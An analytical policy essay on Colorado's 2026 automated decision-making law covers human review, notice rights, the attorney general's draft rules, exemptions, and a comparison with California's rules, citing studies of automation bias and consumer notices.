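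Under the 2026 act, the whole opportunity to correct data and ask for human review depends on what is commercially reasonable. The grocery chain rejected 360 applicants without opening their applications. If 72 of them ask for a review and each review takes half an hour of a manager's time at $40 an hour, the chain spends $1,440. If all 360 ask, it spends $7,200 to fill one job that pays $45,000. The chain bought the software to avoid this work, so it will be tempted to call the reviews commercially unreasonable. The right could therefore be weakest where software rejects the most people.

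The August draft would make that argument harder. It puts the burden on the deployer to show with specific evidence that a review is not commercially reasonable, and lists factors to weigh:

- the type of review, its marginal cost and whether it is technically feasible
- how serious and how reversible the harm is
- what a look at the original evidence would add
- the deployer's size and capacity, and whether it can find qualified reviewers

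The draft also presumes that a review is reasonable when the harm is a "severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need". Its example is a company that declines to renew a low-income tenant's lease. The example treats a denial of housing as a denial of a basic need, so the presumption would probably cover the Aurora rental applicant, though the landlord could argue that losing one apartment is not irreversible because she can rent another. The draft has no similar example for the warehouse applicant.

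In California, a business must either let people opt out of an automated decision or let them appeal to a person who can overturn it, Zweifel-Keegan explains. This requirement does not apply to hiring or admission tools that only assess someone's ability to perform, as long as they work and do not unlawfully discriminate. Colorado has no such exception, so some job applicants there can ask for a review that California would not require.

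Patients in Colorado have weaker rights to correction and human review than the 2024 act would have given them. SB 26-189's sections on correction and review do not apply to most health-care providers' decisions about patients. A provider that uses software to decide who gets financial help only has to tell patients how to seek correction and, "where applicable", human review. The 2024 act's exemption for health-care providers covered only recommendations that were not high risk and that a clinician had to take action to implement.

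### What the reviewer has to do

The 2024 act did not define human review. A leasing clerk could have glanced at the 540, confirmed that it was below 600 and sent a second refusal within a minute. The Colorado General Assembly ruled this out in section 1701(15) of the 2026 act, which sets five conditions:

| The reviewer must | In the Aurora case |
|---|---|
| Have authority to approve, change or override the decision | A clerk who can only pass on complaints does not qualify. |
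| Consider relevant, available primary evidence | She reads the court record itself, not just the software's summary of it. |
| Have training for the review | She knows how to check whether a court record belongs to an applicant. |
| Not default to the software's output | She cannot uphold the refusal merely because 540 is below 600. |
| Have enough information about the output's intended use, limits, inputs and principal factors | She knows that the judgment lowered the score and that the software sometimes confuses people with similar names. |

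This is the clearest improvement in the new law. The rule against defaulting to the software's output will be difficult to enforce, though, because a reviewer who agrees with the software in 99 cases out of 100 may be careless or may simply be using good software. The August draft's record-keeping rules could help because they require timestamps. If one manager completed 60 reviews in an hour, the timestamps would give the attorney general evidence of careless review without any need to prove what the manager was thinking.

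The definition also lets the manager who refused the applicant review her own decision, sets no deadline, and does not require the landlord to explain the result.

### The dispute over the draft rules

The August draft adds most of what the definition lacks. The reviewer must, "whenever feasible", be someone who did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did. Management may not steer or retaliate against the reviewer. The landlord must confirm that it has received a request within 10 days, finish the review within 45 days, and give reasons specific to the applicant's evidence.

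Two law firms that represent employers commented on the draft. Ogletree Deakins (2026) described it as expanding the right to human review, and Fisher Phillips thought it went well beyond the statute, including on who may conduct the review. The consumer-lending trade group AFSA (2026) argued more broadly that several of the August rules exceeded the department's authority and that AFSA's members needed much more time.

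Crenshaw makes a similar objection to Rule 8.7 in the October draft. He argues that the act requires only a trained person with authority to override the decision, and that the rule is more prescriptive. His summary omits three of the five conditions in the table. His objection is stronger on points the act doesn't address, such as the reviewer's independence. Still, the legislature told the attorney general to "clarify and implement" these rights, and a deadline or a rule against reviewing one's own decision seems a fair way to do that. The requirement to suspend adverse outcomes is more vulnerable to a legal challenge, because it delays the decision itself and the act doesn't mention it.

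The August draft forbids the use of automated decision-making technology to "assist" in a human review, but elsewhere it directs deployers to correct faulty software and run the decision again. The draft could avoid this contradiction by allowing the reviewer to rerun the software but not to leave the decision to it.

Consumer groups have the opposite complaint. EPIC's counsel Kara Williams testified at the October hearing that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility. An example in the August draft shows how this could happen with human review. A store's software denies a shopper a credit card, and she asks for a review. The reviewer checks that the software worked and that her credit score was below the cut-off, then confirms the denial without examining the underlying evidence. This review would comply with the draft rules, although the act requires a reviewer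 to consider primary evidence and not default to the software's output.

The Aurora landlord could follow the same steps. Its software also worked as designed when it subtracted 90 points for an eviction judgment in the file. The applicant would be protected only if her request identified the mistake, because under the draft the reviewer is then expected to look at the evidence she sends.

### Whether human reviewers catch mistakes

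Even a review that meets all five conditions helps only if reviewers are willing and able to disagree with software. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington tested this by having 528 people choose among job candidates for 16 occupations, sometimes alone and sometimes with recommendations from a simulated AI system. The résumés were of comparable quality and indicated race through names and membership of affinity groups. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, participants chose white, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates at equal rates. When the system favored one group, participants favored the same group in up to 90% of cases. Some followed biased recommendations even though they thought the advice was poor or unimportant.

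The participants were making hypothetical choices, and a real manager might take more care. But in a larger experiment with professionals, human oversight did not prevent discrimination. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul and colleagues, 2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment with 1,400 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany. The staff made hiring and lending choices with advice from either a discriminatory system or one designed to be fair, and they were equally likely to follow both. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

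People are better at catching software's errors when they have information that the software lacks. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child abuse see a risk score for each family. A technical fault caused the system to display some wrong scores, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault as a natural experiment. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records.

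*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found a related pattern across 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when the people were better at the task than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better.

None of these studies tested a review that a rejected person had asked for. The reviewer in such a case starts with a complaint and perhaps new evidence, and so should be more alert than someone working through a stack of recommendations. The Aurora applicant has a good chance because she can give the reviewer a court record with another woman's date of birth on it.

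The warehouse applicant is in a much weaker position. Suppose the software marked her down for an employment gap, and she asks for a review. The reviewer opens her application, sees that the gap is real and upholds the rejection. Her application doesn't show that the software passed 14% of the men and 6% of the women. The act requires the reviewer to have enough information to understand the output's "material limitations", which could include such a disparity. But the reviewer will know about it only if the vendor or the chain has looked for it.

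## Whether notice can protect consumers

The 2024 act was risk-based regulation, which makes an organization look for harm and reduce it before it occurs. The 2026 act relies mainly on notice, which means a business tells people about a decision and they have to respond to it themselves.

Notice protects a person only if the law covers the decision and the person sees the notice, understands it well enough to spot a problem, and acts on it. If the same fault affects thousands of people, action by the few who respond must also lead to a correction for everyone else.

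The success rates of the first four steps multiply. If each step works for 80% of the people who completed the one before, 41% of people complete all four (0.8⁴ = 0.41). If each works for half, only 6% do. A notice law can still be worth having if only 6% of people complete these steps, but it can't be the main protection.

### When software counts

Under the 2024 act, an output was a substantial factor if it assisted the decision and could alter the outcome. Under the 2026 act, an output materially influences the decision only if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

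Suppose a leasing manager reads a rental application in full, sees that software scored the applicant 540, and phones the previous landlord, who says the applicant damaged the apartment. She declines the application. The 2024 act would have applied because the score could have changed her decision. Whether the 2026 act applies depends on whether the score did affect her decision, and she may not know if it did.

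Under the new test, an output can affect an outcome by ranking, scoring or recommending, or by otherwise meaningfully altering "how a consequential decision is made". That phrase refers to the process, so a score that a manager weighs could count even if she would have reached the same result without it. A narrower reading is that the score must have changed the result. The Colorado legislature seems to have expected this dispute, because it invited the attorney general to settle it with presumptions, examples and objective indicators.

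The 2026 act is narrower for software that produces no score. A recruiter might ask a general-purpose chatbot to summarize 400 résumés and read only the summaries. The 2024 act covered any AI content about a person that served as a basis for the decision, but the 2026 act excludes tools used solely to summarize or organize information for human review. The employer would therefore not have to tell an applicant about a summary that left out three years of her experience, even though the omission could keep her from getting the job just as a low score could. The exclusion no longer applies once the chatbot ranks or recommends applicants.

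### The presumption in Rule 6

In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law proposed two standards for deciding when an output is more than a trivial factor, and asked the public which to adopt, according to the law firm Seyfarth. Under both, the department would presume material influence if, for example, the output narrowed the options or set a threshold, according to Fisher Phillips. That firm told employers to expect the act to cover any tool that ranks or scores people. Deployers could rebut the presumption more easily under Standard 2, according to the legal blog Byte Back.

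The department chose Standard 2 for Rule 6, on material influence, in its interim draft of 6 October. The rule presumed material influence whenever an output concerned the individual, had been reviewed by the decision-maker, and was "consistent with the outcome". Crenshaw objected for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this confused correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer who independently agreed with accurate software would trigger the presumption. Crenshaw argued that the rule would therefore penalize accuracy and discourage employers from paying for human review.

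The point about correlation is right, and agreement between a score and a decision can prove very little. Suppose a manager has to choose 40 of 400 applicants to interview, and the software gives 360 of them low scores. If she follows the scores, everyone she rejects has a low score. If she looks at the scores but ignores them, about 90% of the people she rejects will have low scores anyway. If half of all managers follow the scores and half ignore them, learning that a rejected applicant had a low score raises the probability that the manager followed the scores from 50% to only 1 ÷ (1 + 0.9), or about 53%.

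But a presumption does not have to be strong evidence. It determines who must produce the evidence, and the manager knows what she read, while the applicant does not. A mistake in the applicant's favor also places little burden on the business, which only has to send a letter and perhaps offer a review, without any finding of wrongdoing.

Crenshaw was also concerned about fixed cut-offs. The October draft let a deployer rebut the presumption by showing that it had applied a hard cut-off consistently, but the Chamber wanted the department to exclude such tools altogether. Exclusion makes sense for the home-buying grant in the August draft, where software only compares an applicant's income with a $75,000 limit. It makes much less sense for the Aurora landlord who declines everyone below 600, because the software's prediction determines who falls below the number the landlord chose. If applying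 a cut-off consistently were enough to exempt a tool from the act, the most automated refusals would be the easiest to exempt.

Attorney General Phil Weiser adopted revised rules on 19 November, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruiting newsletter. The rules were not yet final as of 3 December. If their adoption started the 28 days that xAI has to return to court, the deadline is 17 December.

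Staney quotes a presumption that applies when an output ranks, scores, classifies or recommends a person and the deployer reviewed it before or during the decision. The decision no longer seems to have to match the output, but a deployer can cite a mismatch as one way to rebut the presumption. This change answers the Chamber's logical objection by broadening the presumption, which the Chamber did not want.

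The deployer can also rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. In the rules' example, a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews each candidate and also looks at an AI score. The presumption applies because she saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. The employer cannot rebut it if she simply hires the first name on a ranked list.

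This is a sensible test of whether a human made the decision, but the employer applies it first, in private. An employer that believes it can rebut the presumption may send no letter, which leaves a rejected applicant with nothing to challenge. New York City's hiring law had the same problem. Colorado's version is better in one respect, because it gives an employer that wants to rely on human judgment a reason to write down what the human did.

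### Who falls outside the act

The 2026 act also excludes or partly exempts whole fields. The 2024 act had exemptions as well, but they fell in different places:

| Decision or business | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Health-care providers and health plans deciding about patients | Exempt only for recommendations that were not high risk and that a clinician had to act on | Mostly exempt, apart from a general notice and disclosures about financial assistance |
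| Insurers under Colorado's 2021 insurance law | Counted as compliant | Counted as compliant in insurance, but not in hiring |
| Banks | Counted as compliant if their regulators' standards were at least as strict | Covered, but can combine state and federal notices |
| Legal services | Covered | Not covered |
| Businesses with fewer than 50 employees | Some excused from risk programs and assessments | Covered in full |
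| Fraud prevention | Covered if the software was a substantial factor in a consequential decision | Excluded |
| Advertising and marketing | No general exclusion | Excluded |

The largest exemption is for health care. It applies to "covered entities" under the federal health privacy law, which include most hospitals, doctors and health plans, and to companies that provide services to them. A patient whose hospital uses software to choose who gets extra nursing care has no right under the act to learn what role the software played in her case or to ask for a review. Section 1707, on liability for discrimination, still applies.

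A provider gets this exemption only if it operates from a location in Colorado. So a patient in Pueblo who uses a telehealth company based in Texas may have more rights under the act than one who visits a hospital in Denver. This is an odd result for patients, though the legislature may have wanted to spare local hospitals extra work while still regulating out-of-state companies.

The notice requirement is less clear for health insurance. Section 1708 requires some insurers that fall outside the 2021 law to send the ordinary notice after an adverse outcome, but it also exempts health plans from the rules on that notice. A health plan would probably rely on the exemption.

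The exclusion for fraud prevention could matter a lot for public benefits. Suppose a state agency's software flags a man's application for food assistance as suspicious because he shares an address with someone who committed fraud, and the agency stops processing it. The 2024 act excluded anti-fraud software unless it was a substantial factor in a consequential decision, so the act would probably have covered this flag. The 2026 act excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology without that qualification. The legislature could have required the agency to tell him that software had flagged his application without revealing how the software works, which there is good reason to keep from criminals.

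The exclusion for advertising leaves another group without notice. If software shows an apartment listing mostly to white users, the people who never see it do not apply, so they receive no refusal and no notice.

Lenders have the opposite complaint. AFSA's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) warns that the act has no exemption for financial services and could cover routine financial processes that federal laws already govern. This is partly fair, since lenders already have to give reasons for refusing credit. But federal law does not generally give borrowers a human reviewer, so the two sets of rights only partly overlap.

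Ogletree Deakins tells employers that the act is narrower in scope but "broader in reach" than the 2024 act, because it gives employees and job applicants rights that the Colorado Privacy Act does not. The 2024 act also covered hiring, so this reach is not really new. Most people who apply for ordinary jobs, apartments and loans will probably be covered, so the first premise holds for them, though it fails for most patients.

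### Reading and understanding a notice

People seldom read routine notices. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in 1,000 shoppers opened the license agreement, and most who did left too soon to have read much of it.

The link that the 2026 act allows beside an "Apply" button resembles those agreements. People see it while they are trying to do something else, and they can't negotiate over it. A renter who needs an apartment will probably apply whether or not she opens the link.

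People should be much more likely to read the letter sent after a refusal, because it arrives once, concerns only them and explains something they want to know. The software study is therefore strong evidence against relying on the first notice but weak evidence against relying on this letter. Still, an emailed letter can go to spam, and someone who has applied for 60 jobs may stop opening rejections.

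Consumers may also read a notice without understanding it. In *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures* (2007), Lacko and Pappalardo of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tested 819 recent mortgage customers on the disclosure forms then in use. On average, they answered 61% of the questions correctly, and about half could not identify the loan amount. The average rose to 80% with a form the researchers designed.

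In that study, many people failed to understand a document about the largest debt of their lives, but a better form removed almost half of the errors. The improvement supports the attorney general's detailed rules on plain language and format, which businesses tend to see as excessive.

A consumer can notice a mistake only if she sees the fact that is wrong, and even a clear letter may leave it out. The FTC tested something similar in a 2012 study, in which researchers helped 1,001 people review their own credit reports. About 26% found at least one error that might have affected their credit. Of those who filed a dispute, about four in five got some change to a report.

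These results are encouraging for a right to see one's data. But the participants had the complete file and an expert beside them, whereas the Aurora applicant would have to request her file and check it alone. Contestability's published comment on the draft rules likewise argues that an invitation to appeal is not enough if people cannot identify the grounds for the decision.

### How many people act

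The best recent numbers come from health insurance, where people have long received denial letters and had a right to appeal. KFF, a health policy research group, published two analyses of 2023 data in January 2025. In plans sold through HealthCare.gov, patients appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims, and insurers upheld 56% of the appealed denials. In Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare, people appealed 11.7% of refusals to approve treatment in advance, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the appealed refusals.

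The gap between 1% and 11.7% may partly reflect differences between the two kinds of denial. Many denied claims involve paperwork after the treatment, and the patient may owe nothing. But when an insurer refuses to approve treatment in advance, the patient can be left without an operation, and a doctor often files the appeal. That suggests people use a right more when the stakes are obvious and a professional helps them. Rejected job applicants usually have no professional to help them appeal.

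In the Medicare figures, appeals corrected about one refusal in ten (0.117 × 0.817 = 9.6%). Nobody knows how many of the others were wrong. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so insurers might have reversed the rest less often. If they would have reversed them half as often, or 41% of the time, then another 36% of all refusals (0.883 × 0.41) would have been wrong and stood, almost four for every one corrected on appeal.

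A 2009 credit card law both informed borrowers and restrained lenders, so the two approaches can be compared directly. It required lenders to print on each bill the monthly payment that would clear the balance in three years, and it limited certain fees. *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, 2015) found that the new line on the bill raised the share of borrowers who made that payment by about half a percentage point, and that the fee limits saved borrowers an estimated $11.9 billion a year.

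The fee limits worked better because borrowers did not have to do anything. The comparison with Colorado isn't perfect, since a legislature cannot cap unfairness in a hiring model with one number, as it can a fee. The 2024 act's duty of care was much vaguer than a fee limit, but like a fee limit, it did not depend on what a rejected applicant knew or did.

Colorado's reviews could also work better than these figures suggest. The August draft required a clearly labeled link, barred businesses from making people create a new account, and banned retaliation against anyone who used their rights. According to Staney, the adopted rules keep the 45-day limit for human reviews. An employer that makes reviews easy to request might get many requests, but it has little reason to want them.

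### When complaints add up

Even a successful complaint may correct only one file. The credit bureau TransUnion once sold lenders an alert that flagged people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers by comparing only their first and last names with a government list. Sandra Cortez, who was not on the list, sued and won, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2010. Sergio Ramirez found out about his own alert in 2011, when a car dealer refused to sell to him. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people. In a 2021 Supreme Court dissent in his case, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that TransUnion had made "surprisingly few changes" after losing to Cortez, and had not even begun comparing birth dates.

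This is almost the same mistake as the one in the Aurora applicant's file. Individual action eventually exposed it on a large scale, which supports the idea behind notice. But Ramirez could sue, and federal credit law required TransUnion to follow reasonable procedures to make its reports accurate. People often cite that law as a model of notice, but it has always included a preventive duty too. Colorado's 2026 act has no such duty and gives individuals no right to sue.

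Complaints also have to reach someone who can see a pattern. Suppose a screening company attaches the wrong records to 5,000 renters a year, spread evenly over 1,000 landlords, and 2% of those renters, or 100, complain. If the complaints fall at random, about 905 landlords receive none, 90 receive one, and only five receive two or more. Nearly every landlord who receives a complaint can therefore honestly regard it as a single mistake.

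The screening company would recognize the pattern at once if it saw all 100 complaints, but the 2026 act does not make landlords pass them on. The attorney general might also see it if people write to his office and his staff compare the complaints. He could help with a simple rule asking deployers to count how often their reviewers reverse a decision and report the total to the developer. If reviewers reverse 40% of one product's refusals, the product is probably faulty.

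Counting reversals would not find a disparity between groups, because each person's data may be correct. For example, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied software that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care by predicting how much each patient would cost. Black patients tended to receive less care than equally sick white patients, so they cost less, and the software rated them as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised the share of automatically selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

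No patient could have discovered that from her own file. Her diagnoses and bills were accurate, and a human reviewer who checked them would have found nothing to correct. The researchers found the problem because they had thousands of records that included race, health and scores. They then worked with the software's maker on a version that greatly reduced the bias. The 2024 act would have pushed companies to check for bias in this way. Under the 2026 act, the hospital would not have to tell most patients that the software was used in their case.

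The same applies to the grocery chain's 1,000 applications, where the gap appeared only when someone compared the groups. The August draft would allow, but not require, deployers to publish aggregate statistics about their software's outputs, and it does not mention race or sex.

Individual action works reasonably well for errors that a person can recognize, provided that somebody gathers the complaints. But when accurate data contain a disparity, there is no error for a person to recognize.

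### The case for the 2026 act

Supporters can accept much of this and still prefer the new law. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the change as a shift in focus from the technology to its results. A rejected renter can use a letter with a deadline, a link to her data and a reviewer who can approve her more than she can use a risk management program in a landlord's files. More people may lose a home or a job because of an ordinary mistake than because of a hidden statistical disparity. The 2026 act gives them better tools for challenging such mistakes, although it doesn't give them the reasons for the decision.

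Notice can also change a company's behavior before anybody reads it. A landlord that has to describe a score's role in its decisions may ask its vendor for a score it can explain. Federal credit law had some similar effect on lenders, but it required them to give reasons for denying credit. A landlord that has to disclose only that software was involved risks much less embarrassment, so it has less reason to change.

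Notice is probably cheaper than testing for a company that rejects few people, but it may not be for one that rejects thousands. Even the easiest route, adding a Colorado disclosure to a federal notice, requires a business to draft the disclosure, build it into lending systems, coordinate with other companies and train staff. AFSA complained in September that businesses might have two months or less to prepare once the requirements were settled. Human review needs qualified people and access to the evidence. These costs rise with the number of people a business rejects, whereas a vendor can test a model once for all its customers.

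The best argument for relying on notice is that it is politically viable, and a modest right that takes effect in January 2027 helps applicants more than a strong duty that nobody enforces. Colorado lawmakers delayed the 2024 act and then replaced it before anyone had enforced it. Similar bills struggled elsewhere, and Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed one in 2025. Texas enacted an AI law that year but limited its ban on discrimination to systems developed or used with the intent to discriminate. Colorado's 2026 act passed both chambers by wide margins.

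This argument explains why lawmakers settled for notice, but it doesn't show that notice will protect people. A law that survives because it requires little of businesses may be popular for the wrong reason. Lawmakers also passed the bill by large majorities days before the session ended, when the alternative was a law that almost nobody in government wanted to enforce.

### The case against it

Consumer groups argue that notice puts the burden on consumers, who know the least. The Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay joined EPIC's October comments on the proposed rules. They called the rules a positive step, so they were not asking Colorado to scrap notice, but they shared EPIC's concern that deployers could evade responsibility.

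Under Rule 6, a deployer can avoid every duty in the act by proving that a person made the decision independently. If that is true, the software did little damage. But if a manager spends a few minutes on each file and records a longer time on a form, the applicant loses the letter, the right to correct personal data and the review. Staney, who writes for employers, doubts that many recruiting teams could now prove they carry out a real review. The attorney general therefore has plenty to examine, but he has to learn about a case first.

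Organized labor's objection starts with people who still work for the company. A warehouse worker who lost a promotion because of software may not want to accuse her employer of using bad data, even if the rules forbid retaliation. She also can't see how the software scored anyone else. In October 2025 the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of unions in the United States, announced a program on AI that called for stronger bargaining rights as well as transparency. A union can ask an employer for information about all the workers it represents, so it can find patterns that no single worker could. It can also bargain over the software before the employer introduces it.

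This is a good answer to the problem of scattered complaints, but most private-sector workers have no union, and applicants almost never do. For them, someone else, such as the employer, the vendor, an auditor or the state, has to look at the whole group, because even a person who reads every notice and uses every right can't compare herself with 999 strangers. The critics' case is strongest on this point, since it doesn't depend on people being careless or companies acting in bad faith.

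The critics tend to compare the 2026 act with an ideal version of the 2024 one. New York's audits suggest that a poor assessment might have missed the same disparity that notice can't reveal. Still, a company required to assess its system will sometimes find a problem.

### California's combination

California requires both. Its rules on automated decisions under the California Consumer Privacy Act apply from 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's new law. Zweifel-Keegan says the two states have "vastly different thresholds" for which systems they cover.

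| | Colorado's 2026 act | California's privacy rules |
|---|---|---|
| When software counts | It affects the outcome, even if a person decides | It replaces human decision-making, or substantially does |
| Before the decision | A public notice that the business uses it | A notice that also explains how it works |
| Human involvement | A review after an adverse outcome, if commercially reasonable | A right to opt out or to appeal to a person, with exceptions |
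| Explanation on request | The software's name and the data it used | The logic behind the output and how the business used it |
| Risk assessment | None | Before a new use begins |
| Government agencies | Covered | Not covered |

A California business that wants to use such software for hiring, lending or housing must first compare the benefits with the risks to people's privacy and write down its safeguards. For uses that began before 2026, it has until the end of 2027. From April 2028 businesses must send the state's privacy agency a summary of their assessments and certify that they completed them, and the agency can demand the full reports. The rules list unlawful discrimination among the harms a business may consider, but they do not require it to compare men's and women's pass rates.

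Separate California rules, in force since October 2025, apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated systems. Under these rules, whether an employer tested for bias is relevant to a discrimination claim in court. This gives employers a reason to test their systems. Colorado removed such a reason when it dropped the presumption of reasonable care.

The Aurora landlord's software rejects everyone below 600 and no one reads the applications, so both Colorado's and California's laws would cover it if the landlord were large enough and did business in both states. California would require an assessment as well as a notice. If a leasing manager instead studied each score together with references and pay slips, and had the authority to disagree, California's rules on automated decisions would not apply, though Colorado's might.

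CCIA's *Automated Decision-Making Technology Rulemaking* (2026), a letter from a trade association for technology companies, objects that Colorado's threshold is far lower than California's. It is, and the difference burdens companies that operate in both states. But a low threshold is easier to defend for a notice than for an assessment. Colorado could keep its low threshold for notices and require assessments only where software decides alone or screens out most applicants before anyone reads their files. That requirement would have covered the grocery chain's 360 unread applications.

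California's example does not prove that its assessments will work, since the rules on automated decisions had not yet started in early December and many of the assessments are not due for another year. In 2025, after objections from businesses and Governor Gavin Newsom, the state's privacy agency compromised by narrowing its definition of covered software while keeping the duty to assess risks. Colorado lawmakers instead gave up the assessments and kept the broader definition.
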